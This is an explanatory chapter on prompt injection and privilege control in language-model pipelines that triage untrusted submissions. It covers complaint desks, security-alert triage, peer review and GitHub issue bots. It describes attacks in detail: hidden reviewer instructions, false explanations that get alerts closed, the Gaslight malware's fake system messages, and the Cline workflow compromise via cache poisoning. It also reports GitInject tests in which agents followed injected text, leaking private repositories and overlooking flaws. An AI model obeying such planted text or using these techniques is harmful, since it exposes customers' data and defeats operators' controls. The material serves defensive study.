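# Privilege and escalation control in language model pipelines that process untrusted input

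## How a submission moves through a pipeline, and which stages hold authority

Banks, councils, software companies and public agencies receive more complaints, support tickets, bug reports and security alerts than their staff can easily read. Many of them now use a language model, a program trained to continue text, to read each item first. This triage model decides the item's category and priority, and which person or model should receive it next. A chain of programs like this is called a pipeline, and the text or files that enter it from someone the operator has no reason to trust are called a submission.

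A triage model has to read text from strangers, and that text can steer it. How much harm this causes depends largely on the model's privilege, meaning what it is technically able to read, change or send, regardless of its prompt (the text it works from, including the operator's instructions).

*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, May 2026) describes one such system at NatWest, a British bank. A chat agent questions customers about a suspicious payment, classifies the case as fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive, and hands it to a specialist team. A second model watches for customers who want to stop or seem vulnerable, and moves them to another channel such as a direct phone line. On about 3,000 synthetic cases, which the bank derived from transcripts of old calls, the best of five language models improved classification accuracy by 30.6% relative to the older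 telephone menu. The bank calls the agent deployed, but the results come from those synthetic cases and from trials by its own experts, so they are weak evidence of how the agent performs with live customers. The agent's authority is narrow. It classifies and routes cases, and the paper mentions no power to open account records.

Other organisations grant their assistants more authority. *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Cisco found assistants tied into ticketing systems at many enterprises, and that some could query internal databases and start automated workflows with limited human involvement. Only 29% of organisations said they were ready to secure such deployments.

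### The complaint desk, stage by stage

A hypothetical complaint desk gets 10,000 submissions a day by web form and email. Reading and sorting them by hand, at three minutes each, would take 500 hours of staff time a day, so the desk uses a triage model. That model can read every customer account, attach records to a case, set the case's priority and escalate it to specialists. A second model then drafts a reply to the submitter from the case file, which is the desk's full record of the complaint.

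| Stage | Reads | Writes | May change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake (ordinary code) | The form or email and any attached files | A new case file with a number, the text and the sender's address | Nothing outside the new case |
| Triage (triage model) | The submission, the operator's instructions, any customer account | A category, a priority and a destination | The case's place in the queue |
| Attachment of records (triage model) | Any customer account | Copies of records into the case file | Who can see those records |
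| Routing (ordinary code) | The category, priority and destination | An entry in a team's queue | Which team gets the case, and how soon |
| Reply (drafting model) | The whole case file | A draft addressed to the submitter | What leaves the desk, once the draft goes out |
| Human review (specialists) | The case file and the draft | An approval, a correction or a decision | The reply, and the customer's account |

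The routing code moves a case based on three fields that the triage model filled in, without reading the complaint itself, so the triage model in effect controls the queues as well as its own tools. The drafting model has no access to customer accounts, but it reads whatever the triage model has attached, and what it writes goes to the submitter. In other pipelines, the drafting stage also issues refunds, closes tickets or changes code.

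The submission also stays in the case file through the last stage. The drafting model and the specialist both read it, and the specialist usually has more authority than any program earlier in the pipeline.

### Instructions and complaint in one sequence

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or part of a word. It predicts the next token from the ones so far and repeats this until the answer is complete. The desk's software may well store the operator's instructions and the complaint as separate messages, with the roles "system" and "user" respectively, but a template joins them before the model runs. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a software library for running language models, explains that the template writes out the messages one after another as a single sequence, usually with control tokens that mark the roles. Two models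 that share the same base model may use different markers, and a model performs drastically worse with the wrong ones. The markers are therefore a convention that each model has learned in training, and nothing outside the model enforces them.

The model's internal representation does not supply the missing boundary either. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out that a conventional model gives a word the same embedding whether it appears in the instructions or in the data, and must infer from context which text to follow and which to process. Their alternative rotates the embeddings of data tokens by a fixed amount, so that the two kinds of text differ from the first layer onward. They tested it by placing an unrelated instruction in either the instruction section or the data section of the prompt.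 A model scored well if it carried out the instruction in the instruction section but not in the data section. Scores rose by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over ordinary versions of the same models. However, these were small open models and some injected instructions still worked, so the method remains a research prototype.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that the models organisations use rely more on how a passage is written than on the role marker around it to identify the speaker.

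Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which text that a visitor typed into a web form ran as a command in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database can never run the text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting a similar fix for language models. He writes that a model does not separate data from instructions, since it only predicts the next token, and that a complete fix may never come. Operators can still put marks around a submission or warn the model about it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates such measures as useful engineering practice that creates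 no hard security boundary.

Prompt injection is text that a model receives for processing but follows as an instruction. The Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit, distinguishes two routes in a report summarised in Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026). The attacker either interacts with the model himself (direct prompt injection) or places the text in a web page, email or document that a model later reads (indirect prompt injection). David C gives the indirect example of a job applicant who hides a request for approval in a CV, knowing that a recruiter's model will score it. The text can be invisible to people as long as the model can parse it, according to OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of software risks.

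Injection at the complaint desk is indirect, because the submitter writes to the desk and the triage model receives his words as material to sort. A NatWest customer who typed the same words into the bank's chat would be attempting a direct injection. The difference matters little to the operator, because in both cases a stranger's text is in the same sequence as the operator's instructions. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 37 attack papers, of which 17 concern direct injection and 20 concern indirect injection.

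### Least privilege and the confused deputy

If text can steer the model, the operator's firmest control is over what the model is able to do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the principle of least privilege for computers shared by many people. Each program and each user gets only the access that its task needs. An error then does less damage, and when someone misuses a permission, investigators have fewer programs to examine.

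They illustrate differing authority with an airline. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply, while a boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for the flights in his charge. The complaint desk's triage model is like a reservation agent who has been given every passenger list. It can open every account, although sorting a complaint about a late parcel may well require a look at the complainant's own account but hardly ever at anyone else's.

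A second old idea explains how a submitter can use access that belongs to the desk. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Its customers ran a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language, and Tymshare gave the compiler permission to save them in its home directory. That directory also held the company's billing file.

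A customer could ask the compiler for debugging output and name a file to receive it. One customer gave the name of the billing file. He wasn't allowed to write to that file, but the compiler was, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from two sources, its owner and the customer running it, and had no way to keep them apart. A component with legitimate authority becomes a confused deputy when someone who lacks that authority induces the component to use it for them. The code that wrote the debugging file was correct when written but became wrong when Tymshare added the permission for the home directory. Discovering this would have required checking every place where the compiler wrote a file.

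Least privilege would have only partly protected Tymshare. If the compiler had been allowed to write only to the statistics file, it could not have overwritten the billing records, but a customer could still have destroyed the statistics file by naming it as the output file. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use its own capability for the statistics file, so no request could make it use the wrong authority.

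The triage model is a deputy of the same kind. It has the desk's access to every account, and it acts on text from someone who should have access to one account at most. The compiler at least received the customer's file name through an input meant for file names, but the model receives the submitter's words in the same sequence as the operator's instructions. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He argues that engineers can fix a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the likelihood and impact of confusion in a language model. He endorses the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it is processing, which came from an exchange between the software developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. If the complaint desk applied this rule strictly, the triage model would have no more access than the submitter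 while reading the complaint.

### Two meanings of escalation

Complaint staff and security engineers use "escalation" to mean different things. Case escalation is the routine work of sending a case to a more senior team, a human reviewer or a faster queue. Atreya and colleagues use the word in this sense when they discuss missed and unnecessary escalations at the bank. Privilege escalation is gaining the use of permissions that one does not hold. Wang and colleagues use this term for untrusted input taking over a model's actions.

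Sending a report of a gas leak to a specialist within a minute is a good case escalation. A submitter whose text causes the triage model to open a neighbour's account has achieved privilege escalation, even if his case never moves. Some attacks involve both. If injected text gets a trivial complaint sent to the specialists, the case has escalated and the submitter has used the desk's authority to set priorities.

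### What the attacker controls and what he may want

The attacker controls only the submission. He can write any text, attach any file, choose when to submit and try again under another name. He cannot alter the operator's instructions, the desk's code, the models or other people's accounts, and he sees only what the desk sends him. These assumptions are modest, and in 28 of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected, the attacker also cannot see the model's internals.

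With that much control he may want any of several things from the complaint desk:

- Another customer's data. The triage model would have to attach the wrong person's records, and the drafting model would have to repeat them in a reply that goes out.
- Faster treatment. One wrong priority is enough, and the case then looks like any other urgent case.
- A buried case. A contractor who must report his own fault to the desk may want the report on file and unread, which a low priority or the wrong category can achieve.
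- A swamped queue. If many submissions each trigger a case escalation, the specialists run out of hours and urgent complaints wait behind false ones.
- Needless exposure of someone's records to staff. The triage model attaches records that have no bearing on the complaint, and employees with no reason to see them do. Nothing leaves the organisation, and the person concerned has still lost some privacy.

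Only the first of these needs a reply to carry information back to the attacker. The others only need the triage model to write a wrong value in a field or copy the wrong records, both of which it has permission to do. Most published attacks also target integrity, meaning that the attacker changes what a system does. Wang and colleagues put 30 of the 37 papers in this category, four under confidentiality and two under availability.

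This threat model excludes two other dangers because they require access to something besides the submission. One is a dishonest employee at the desk. The other is an attacker who plants text in a model's training data or in the reference documents it uses, which Wang and colleagues call supply-chain injection.

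## How text in a submission changes the triage decision

A triage decision is a few short pieces of text, such as "urgent" in the priority field or a team's name in the destination field. The model predicts them token by token like any other text, so the wording of the submission shifts their probabilities. The operator usually wants this, since a report of a fire should make "urgent" more likely than a report of a late parcel does, but injected text shifts the probabilities in the same way.

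In *Ranked but Not Stopped*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked gpt-6-luna, a commercial model that returns a probability for each allowed label, to classify a sports article as World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. It gave Sports a probability of 1.00. They then added a short note at the end of the article falsely stating that editors had filed it under world news, and the model gave World 0.80 and Sports 0.20. A program that files articles under the most probable label would have misfiled this one under World, with no explanation.

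The complaint desk's routing code would not catch a wrong label of this kind. One wrong field can also affect later ones, because the model writes the fields in order and predicts each from the text before it. Once it has written "safety" as the category, it will probably choose a safety team as the destination. The model also writes a request containing an account number, and the desk's software copies that account's records into the case file. Anything in the submission that changes the number changes whose records are copied.

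### Four wrong outcomes

A needless case escalation takes a specialist a few minutes, so the harm depends mostly on how many there are. Suppose the desk's specialists can handle 300 cases a day and normally receive 200 (both figures are invented). If 150 submissions a day, or 1.5% of the total, trigger a needless case escalation, 50 cases are left over every evening, and some of them may be real emergencies. The specialists see the false cases, though, so they may notice the pattern.

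Suppression is the reverse, where the model gives a serious complaint a low priority, or a category such as "duplicate" that leads the desk to close it. The attacker may want only one success, as with the contractor who has to report his own fault. Suppression is also harder to discover, because the person who would recognise the mistake never receives the case.

A case that goes to the wrong team is often sent back, which delays it. However, teams have different permissions. If one team can issue refunds and another can only answer questions, an attacker has a reason to try to reach the first, and the staff there may assume that the case was sent to them for a good reason.

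The fourth outcome, wrongly attached records, harms a customer who submitted nothing. The triage model may open an account because the submission mentions its number or its owner's name. The desk can correct a wrong priority an hour later, but it cannot undo the disclosure once an employee has read the records or sent a reply that quotes them.

Published measurements of needless case escalation and wrongly attached records appear to be lacking. The evidence on wrong labels, inflated grades and closed alerts is much better.

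### Instructions and false claims

A submitter can cause any of these outcomes in two ways. He can include an instruction and hope that the model follows it (prompt injection), or he can lie about the facts. If a customer with an ordinary billing dispute writes that he smells gas, a triage model that escalates his case is doing what the operator asked, and a human clerk would do the same.

Asking whether the decision would have been right if the text were true helps distinguish false claims from embedded instructions. If a reported gas leak were real, sending the case to a specialist would be correct, so the fault lies in the claim. If the model raises the priority because the text told it to, the decision is wrong whatever the facts are. A model that ignored every embedded instruction would resist that kind of manipulation but remain fully exposed to false claims, because triage requires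 it to let the submitter's account affect the priority.

Some texts fall in between. The note in the sports article made a false claim about what the editors had decided, and the model adopted it without being ordered to do anything. A submission to the complaint desk could similarly claim that a member of staff has already approved it for urgent treatment. This lie is easier to handle than the gas leak claim, because the desk's software can identify text from the public web form and check whether any employee has touched the case, while the desk's records can't confirm or refute a smell of gas.

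The operator also cannot require proof before escalating. Someone reporting a real gas leak may have no evidence except the smell, and wrongly delaying an emergency response does far more harm than making an unnecessary visit. An operator who responds quickly to strangers will therefore sometimes escalate false claims.

### A test on security alerts

Security teams face the same problem with alerts, since some of the evidence in an alert may be text the intruder wrote. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a large company's computer systems, based on what Google has published about its own. The simulation included 26 types of attack and innocent activity that resembled them. Conventional detection software combined suspicious events into alerts, and a language model then judged each alert.

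The model received up to 25 of the events behind the alert, plus facts from company records, such as an employee's role and on-call status. It returned a verdict (malicious, benign or needs review), a confidence between 0 and 1, a short summary and a list of the events it had relied on. A "benign" verdict with a confidence of 0.7 or more closed the alert, so no analyst saw it. Canale also tried a stricter rule that let the model close an alert only if its confidence was 0.9 or more and the detection software had rated the alert's risk below 0.9.

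The models missed many real attacks before anyone tried to manipulate them. Without a model, analysts would have received 32.7 false alarms a day. The detection software had found 39 attacks, and for 59 of its alerts, the model's input included at least one event from an attack.

| Model and closing rule | False alarms a day | Attack alerts closed (of 59) | Attacks left with no alert (of 39) |
|---|---|---|---|
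| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, confidence 0.7 | 2.7 | 31 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, stricter rule | 7.3 | 17 | 11 |
| Gemini 4, confidence 0.7 | 3.3 | 21 | 12 |

The stricter rule kept six attacks from being missed but raised 4.6 more false alarms a day. Its confidence threshold is weak because the model itself writes the confidence score. Canale also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on examples that all had a confidence of 0.9. The trained model then gave 0.9 for every alert, so the threshold no longer held anything back.

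The adversarial tests had two rounds, and in both the prompt told the model to treat every field as untrusted data and never as an instruction. In the first round, Canale placed fixed, instruction-like texts in fields that an intruder can write to, such as command lines and the reasons employees enter when they request emergency access, and compared each case with an identical one without the text. The texts had almost no effect. When they filled every field available to the intruder, flash-lite closed one case that it had kept open without them, and kept open three that it had otherwise closed. Gemini 4 closed none and rated the altered cases as malicious. Around 10% of verdicts flipped regardless of the texts, so even the single closure may be chance.

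In the second round, another language model wrote the text, saw the resulting verdict and tried again. Flash-lite had already closed 19 of the 46 available cases without help, which left 27 to attack. It closed 22% of those after one attempt and 56% within eight, or 30% within eight under the stricter rule. Gemini 4 had closed four of 28 cases without help. It closed 17% of the other 24 after the first attempt and no more in the next three, and the stricter rule reduced this to 8%. The texts that worked gave false but plausible explanations of the intruder's activity, for example that it was authorised work, and contained no instructions.

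Eight attempts succeeded in 56% of cases, but would have succeeded in about 86% (1 − 0.78⁸) if every attempt had an independent 22% chance. So some cases were easy to disguise, and others were hard to disguise even with repeated attempts. Failed attempts were also conspicuous, because more than 80% of attempts led the models to call the case malicious. An operator could find such attempts by looking for repeated submissions about the same event.

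Canale concludes that "'Treat every field as data' does not stop content that is data." The results support this, since the false explanations succeeded despite the warning. He never ran the test without the warning, so the results don't show how much it helped against instructions. He also tested only a few cases, in a simulated environment. The attacking model was flash-lite itself, so a better attacker might do more damage. But this attacker learned the verdict after each attempt, while someone writing to the complaint desk would have to guess it from the reply or from how long the reply took.

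Facts from company records helped the model judge what it was told. Without them, the share of attacks that survived flash-lite's triage fell from 30% to 21%, with the same number of false alarms. At the complaint desk, delivery records and the customer's own history could help in a similar way, as long as the submitter cannot write to them.

### Gaslight, malware with a message for the analyst's model

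Attackers have started to include such text in real malware. *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), from the security company SentinelOne's research team, SentinelLABS, describes a Mac program that steals passwords and browser data and gives its operator remote control. Someone uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, on May 22, 2026. SentinelLABS links the program with high confidence to activity aligned with North Korea.

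The program contains 3.5 kilobytes of text that serves no purpose on the victim's computer. It consists of 38 fake system messages, formatted to look like the text that an analysis tool puts around a file before passing it to a language model. The messages report expired credentials, exhausted memory, a full disk and repeated failures. SentinelLABS believes they are meant to make the model give up, cut its analysis short or refuse to continue. Earlier examples were simpler. In 2025, the security company Check Point described a Windows program that contained a single direct instruction to the model.

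Gaslight attempts what this chapter calls suppression, largely through false claims about the state of the analysis. SentinelLABS examined the program without running it and reports no test of the text on any model, so it is unknown whether the text works.

An attacker can also get a complaint ranked low without making the triage model return a false verdict. A submission might cause the model to stop halfway or return an empty answer, leaving the case without a priority. If the routing code treats a missing priority as low, the attack succeeds. The complaint desk can prevent this by sending every incomplete result to a person, but that gives attackers an easy way to add work to the human queue.

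### How often injection changes labels and grades

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's stated goal. These rates vary widely, and a rate means little unless it is compared with how often the model would have done the same thing without the attack.

Yao and colleagues tested the attack closest to misrouting. They took 200 news articles, picked a wrong topic for each at random and inserted five kinds of text in three positions, which gave up to 3,000 attempts per model. They counted an attempt as a success only if the model chose the attacker's topic and had not chosen it for the clean article. In one run, Kimi-K3 chose the attacker's topic 426 times, Qwen3.8-Flash 550 times, gpt-6-luna 685 times and open-bosun, an open model built for such decisions, 1,518 times. The plain false note used in the sports example succeeded in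 16% to 50% of attempts on the first three models, and a version with one more handwritten sentence succeeded in 95% to 99%. The probability that a model reports for its chosen topic gives only limited warning, because it is high for many of the wrong answers.

These rates are for undefended classifiers, since no prompt told the models to disregard instructions in the articles. They also show how much a test's result depends on the attacker's effort. An operator who had tried only the plain note on one of these models might have concluded that most attacks fail.

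Results are similar for industrial documents. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), 65.1% of 3,000 injection trials on documents such as product specifications succeeded. The success rate was 59.0% when models assigned goods to customs categories and 64.0% when they classified hazards from safety data sheets. Attempts to falsify the output succeeded most often, at 74% to 97% depending on the task. The figures pool several models, so they don't show which model an operator should avoid.

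The most detailed evidence on graders comes from peer review, in which researchers grade each other's papers before publication. In June 2025, readers found that some online papers contained hidden requests for language models to review them favourably. The first tests were inconclusive. In a trial described in *Publish to Perish* (2025), GPT-4o gave two such papers average ratings of 8.3 and 8 without the hidden text, which left little room for increase. It also still listed weaknesses when the text included an instruction not to. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found that simple hidden text could raise acceptance to 100%, but many of the models recommended acceptance for more than 95% of papers even without it.

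Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, dealt with this problem by considering only papers that a model had scored below 8 out of 10. They had 12 models review 898 papers from the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR, with and without one instruction hidden from human readers. For seven of the models, the table gives the percentage of these lower-scored papers that scored 8 or more with the instruction.

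| Model | Version date | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 94.1 | 91.9 | 25.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 68.6 | 70.9 | 65.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 65.4 | 69.4 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | March 2026 | 68.2 | 47.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.3 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 63.3 | 71.3 | 63.4 |

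The choice of model matters more than how new the model is. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is the newest in the table and among the easiest to manipulate. GPT-5.4 did well partly because it scores harshly. It initially gave around nine in ten papers or more a score below 8, and many of those needed a large increase to reach 8. But the hidden instruction raised its score at all for only 7% to 13% of these papers, against 74% to 79% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so harsh scoring cannot explain most of the difference.

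The same instruction also worked on GPT-4o-mini for 94% of the papers from one conference and 26% of those from another, so an operator can't assume that a rate measured on someone else's documents holds for complaints. Li and colleagues tested one hidden instruction across all the models, and when they varied the wording on Gemini 3 Flash, its effect ranged from slight to almost complete control of the score.

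There is also some evidence that the technique works outside the laboratory. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) explains that the organisers of this machine learning conference hid instructions in the papers they sent out for review. The instructions were meant to subtly alter any review that a language model wrote, and so expose reviewers who had agreed not to use one. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that the organisers identified hundreds of reviewers this way and that the conference rejected just under 500 papers for policy violations. The hidden text therefore worked on tools that people had chosen for themselves, but its success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many reviewers used a model that ignored it.

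### What prompts, delimiters and training achieve

An operator's simplest defence is a sentence in the prompt telling the model to treat the submission as data. This adds more text to the sequence and makes the model less likely to obey the submitter. Instructions in the submitted text almost never worked in Canale's tests and often worked in those of Yao and colleagues, but the warning may not explain the difference, because the two studies used different tasks, texts and mostly different models. Measuring the warning's effect would require running the same attacks on the same model with and without it, which neither study did.

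Delimiters mark where the submission begins and ends. They help the model tell whose text it is reading, and the intake code can remove any copies that a submitter has typed. But a submitter can imitate their general look without copying them, as Gaslight did. Even when the delimiters are intact, Wang and colleagues explain, the attacker's text competes with the operator's for influence over the model. Ye and colleagues' findings on writing style suggest that the attacker's text can often compete well.

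Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source. They give it examples in which sources conflict, such as the operator's prompt and a document, and reward it for following the higher-ranked one. The low rates for GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 show that some current models resist a plain hidden instruction well. Li and colleagues did not investigate why, so the cause may be this training or something else in how the developers built the models.

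After Canale trained Qwen3-4B on labelled alerts, the model wrongly closed 28% of attack prompts, with or without the fixed instruction-like texts. The false explanations developed in response to other models raised this figure to between 36% and 40%, even though the attacker had never adapted them to this model. Further training with rewards for correct verdicts lowered all of these figures, to 15% without added text and 13% to 21% with the false explanations. But the same kind of further training made the model close many more attacks of types it had not seen before.

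None of these measures gives a guarantee. They lower the chance that an attack works, but even a low chance produces failures at high volume. If 200 of the complaint desk's daily submissions contained an attack and 1% of those attacks worked, two would succeed every day (these figures are invented too). Attackers can also search for text that works. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected, 14 use automated search, while developers still test most defences against handwritten examples. A good score on such a test may be a poor guide to how well a defence would resist a determined attacker.

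Some defences score well by making the model pay less attention to outside text. A complaint desk's model that ignored submissions would be immune to attacks in them, but it could not distinguish a report of a gas leak from one about a late parcel. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on tasks that, like triage, require the model to act on what it reads, and none combined strong protection, useful results and speed. Methods that filter or mark text were fast but failed against more sophisticated attacks. Methods that restrict the model's actions enforced firmer limits, but some took up to three times the computation and others refused so early that the model could not finish complex tasks.

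## What a hijacked triage model can reach, and how to narrow it

No prompt or training method stops every attack, so an operator also has to plan for the triage model following malicious instructions in a submission. The damage then depends on the model's effective permissions: what it can read, what it can change, and every route by which its data can reach the attacker. These can be much wider than the permissions an administrator remembers granting.

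The problem is older than language models. Help Net Security's *A stranger has been reading Salesforce and ServiceNow portals worldwide* (2026) describes a campaign against customer portals that banks, telecom operators and public bodies had built on two common business platforms. Someone repeatedly requested records from the portals as an anonymous guest. One portal logged more than 560,000 events from the visitor's address. The visitor needed no password and exploited no flaw in the software. Both platforms give every site a guest account, and the portals returned whatever that account had permission to read. The administrators presumably never meant to make those records public.

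### Three lists for the complaint desk

An operator can work out a model's effective permissions by listing what it can read, what it can change and how data could leave. The table does this for the complaint desk's triage model, as the desk originally built it and after the changes that the rest of this section explains.

| | Before narrowing | After narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Can read | The submission, the operator's instructions, every customer account | The submission, the operator's instructions, a few fields from the account of the customer who logged in |
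| Can change | The category, priority and destination; whose records go into the case file, and so who sees them | The category, priority and destination, each chosen from a fixed list |
| Routes to the attacker | The drafted reply; images and links in the case file; the speed of the reply | A reply to the contact address already on the account, with no images or links written by a model; the speed of the reply |

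Images and links are easily overlooked ways for data to leak. When a specialist opens a case file containing an externally hosted image, the browser contacts the server named in the image's address, and that address can contain data. The speed of the reply to a submission reveals much less, at most a hint of the submission's priority.

Suppose the desk holds 400,000 customer accounts. If the triage model has broad access, one successful injection could expose any of them, and the attacker could repeat the attack to expose more. Narrowing the model's access limits even an attacker who takes complete control of it to reading a few fields about himself.

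An attacker's submission can still get the wrong priority, because the triage model has to set priorities to be useful. Narrowing what the model can reach protects other customers' data well but does little to protect the queue.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two short tests from 2025 make these lists easier to remember. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", as the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent (a model that can call tools) has all three, it can send private data to whoever wrote the untrusted content. Removing any one prevents this kind of theft.

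Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) also covers attacks that steal nothing. It applies until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Until then, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

"Changing state" includes editing a file, making a purchase or moving a case up the queue. If an agent needs all three properties, a person has to approve its actions, according to *Agents Rule of Two*, samsen-knowledge's notes on the rule.

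The complaint desk's original triage model has all three of Meta's properties. The result of Willison's test is less obvious because the triage model sends nothing to anyone, and the drafting model writes the reply. An engineer who examined the triage model alone might conclude that it cannot communicate externally. The test works only when applied to the whole pipeline, since one stage can pass an attack on to the next.

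A more serious weakness is that two properties are often enough to cause harm. The diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) marks every pair of properties as "Safe". A triage model with no access to customer accounts would have only two, because it reads untrusted text and changes the queue, but it could still give a real gas leak a low priority. Evoke Security (2025) also finds the rule's logic faulty, and quotes Meta's own warning that the rule is not a "finish line".

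Both tests also give yes-or-no answers, so access to one account and access to 400,000 accounts both count as access to private data, even though most of the benefit of narrowing comes from the difference between them. The accuracy of the answers also depends on how well the operator knows the system. According to a post on DEV Community, a site for programmers, breaches of the rule usually come from oversights, such as forgetting that anyone can write an issue on a public project or that displaying an image can send data out.

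### The Cline case

Such an oversight let a triage model reach the release process of Cline, an open-source programming assistant with a claimed five million installs. Users report problems with Cline as "issues" on GitHub, which hosts its code. On December 21, 2025, the maintainers added a workflow (a job that GitHub runs automatically after some event) in which Claude Opus 4.5 read, analysed and responded to every new issue.

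In *Clinejection*, Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan, 2026) found that anyone with a GitHub account could start this workflow by opening an issue. The workflow put the issue's title directly into the prompt of a model that could read and edit files, fetch web pages and run shell commands.

The job formally had little authority. According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026), the job's GitHub token could only read the code and write to issues. This token was the credential that let the job act on the project. The job ran on a temporary machine, and the only secret it held directly was the key Cline used to pay for Claude.

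However, the restrictions on the token did not cover the build cache, where GitHub stores a project's downloaded files so that jobs don't have to download them again. Any job on the project's main branch can read and write this cache, even if the job doesn't need it. Cline's nightly release job, which published a test version of the program, loaded software libraries from the same cache. The release job also held the credentials for publishing Cline on two marketplaces for editor extensions and on npm, a registry of JavaScript packages. An attacker who could run commands in the triage job could plant files in the cache, wait for the release job to run them and collect the credentials.

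Those credentials gave the same access as the ones for full releases, because the two marketplaces tie a credential to the publisher rather than to one product, and on npm the test and full versions of Cline's command-line tool shared one package. So a model that sorted bug reports effectively had permission to publish software to every Cline user. No single setting granted this permission, and an administrator who checked only the token would have missed it.

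Khan demonstrated only the first step. He submitted an issue to a copy of the repository he had set up, rather than to Cline's own, and the model ran his command in every attempt. He worked out the remaining steps from Cline's configuration and from his earlier research, in which he had used the same weakness in GitHub's cache. He reported his findings to Cline on January 1, 2026, tried three more times to reach someone, and published them on February 9.

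Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began to replace its credentials. Its staff deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. They checked afterwards, but the management page they used showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one. On February 10 an anonymous person emailed Khan to say they had working credentials for Cline. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked them all.

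On February 17 someone used the remaining npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. The only change from the previous version was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, on the user's machine. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Cline's audit found no unauthorised versions of the editor extensions, which have far more users.

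It is unclear how the intruder got the token. Khan found failed runs of the nightly release job from January 31 to February 3, with traces that suggest someone had tampered with the cache, perhaps using a tool Khan had published. He considers the triage workflow the most obvious way in but does not claim to know that the intruder used it. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the method, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says the intruder "reportedly" used the triage workflow. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states this as fact. The more cautious accounts are better supported, because the evidence shows only that an outsider obtained a valid token and that the triage workflow offered one way to get it.

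The case also shows why revoked credentials need to be tested. Cline now tries the old credential to confirm that it no longer works, and publishes to npm without long-lived tokens. It removed the automated triage, and Rizwan writes that any future version will have read-only access and no shell.

### GitInject's tests on live workflows

Isbarov and colleagues ran complete attacks of this general kind on real infrastructure. Their framework, GitInject, creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a workflow, submits an attack as an outsider would and inspects the repository afterwards. They tried eleven attacks on five workflows, which used Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Cline. The attacker could open issues, comment and propose changes to the code (pull requests), but had no password and could not edit the main code. Some attacks were meant to make the model overlook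 a security flaw in a proposed change. A second model judged whether those attacks had succeeded, and the researchers checked every verdict.

Not every attack applied to every workflow. Attacks succeeded in 15 of 23 tests, and each test gave the same result in all five runs. Credential theft succeeded in five of ten tests, and attempts to hide a security flaw succeeded in five of six. Every supplier's workflow failed at least once. The attack closest to the complaint desk case targeted Cline's assistant, which anyone could call in a comment. The text of an issue led the assistant to publicly post a list of the owner's private repositories.

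Where the attack text arrived made a large difference. Six of nine models refused every instruction in the description of a pull request or issue, except an attack that only increased the bill. But these coding agents also load a file of project instructions from the repository and treat it as the operator's own. If a pull request adds or changes such a file, the agent may load the submitter's version. When the attacks were placed in this file, seven of the nine models carried out both of the ones the researchers tried. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 refused, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Gemini model in the test, complied. A complaint desk would create the same weakness if it let text from submissions into its stored instructions, for instance by having a model update its sorting guidelines from past cases.

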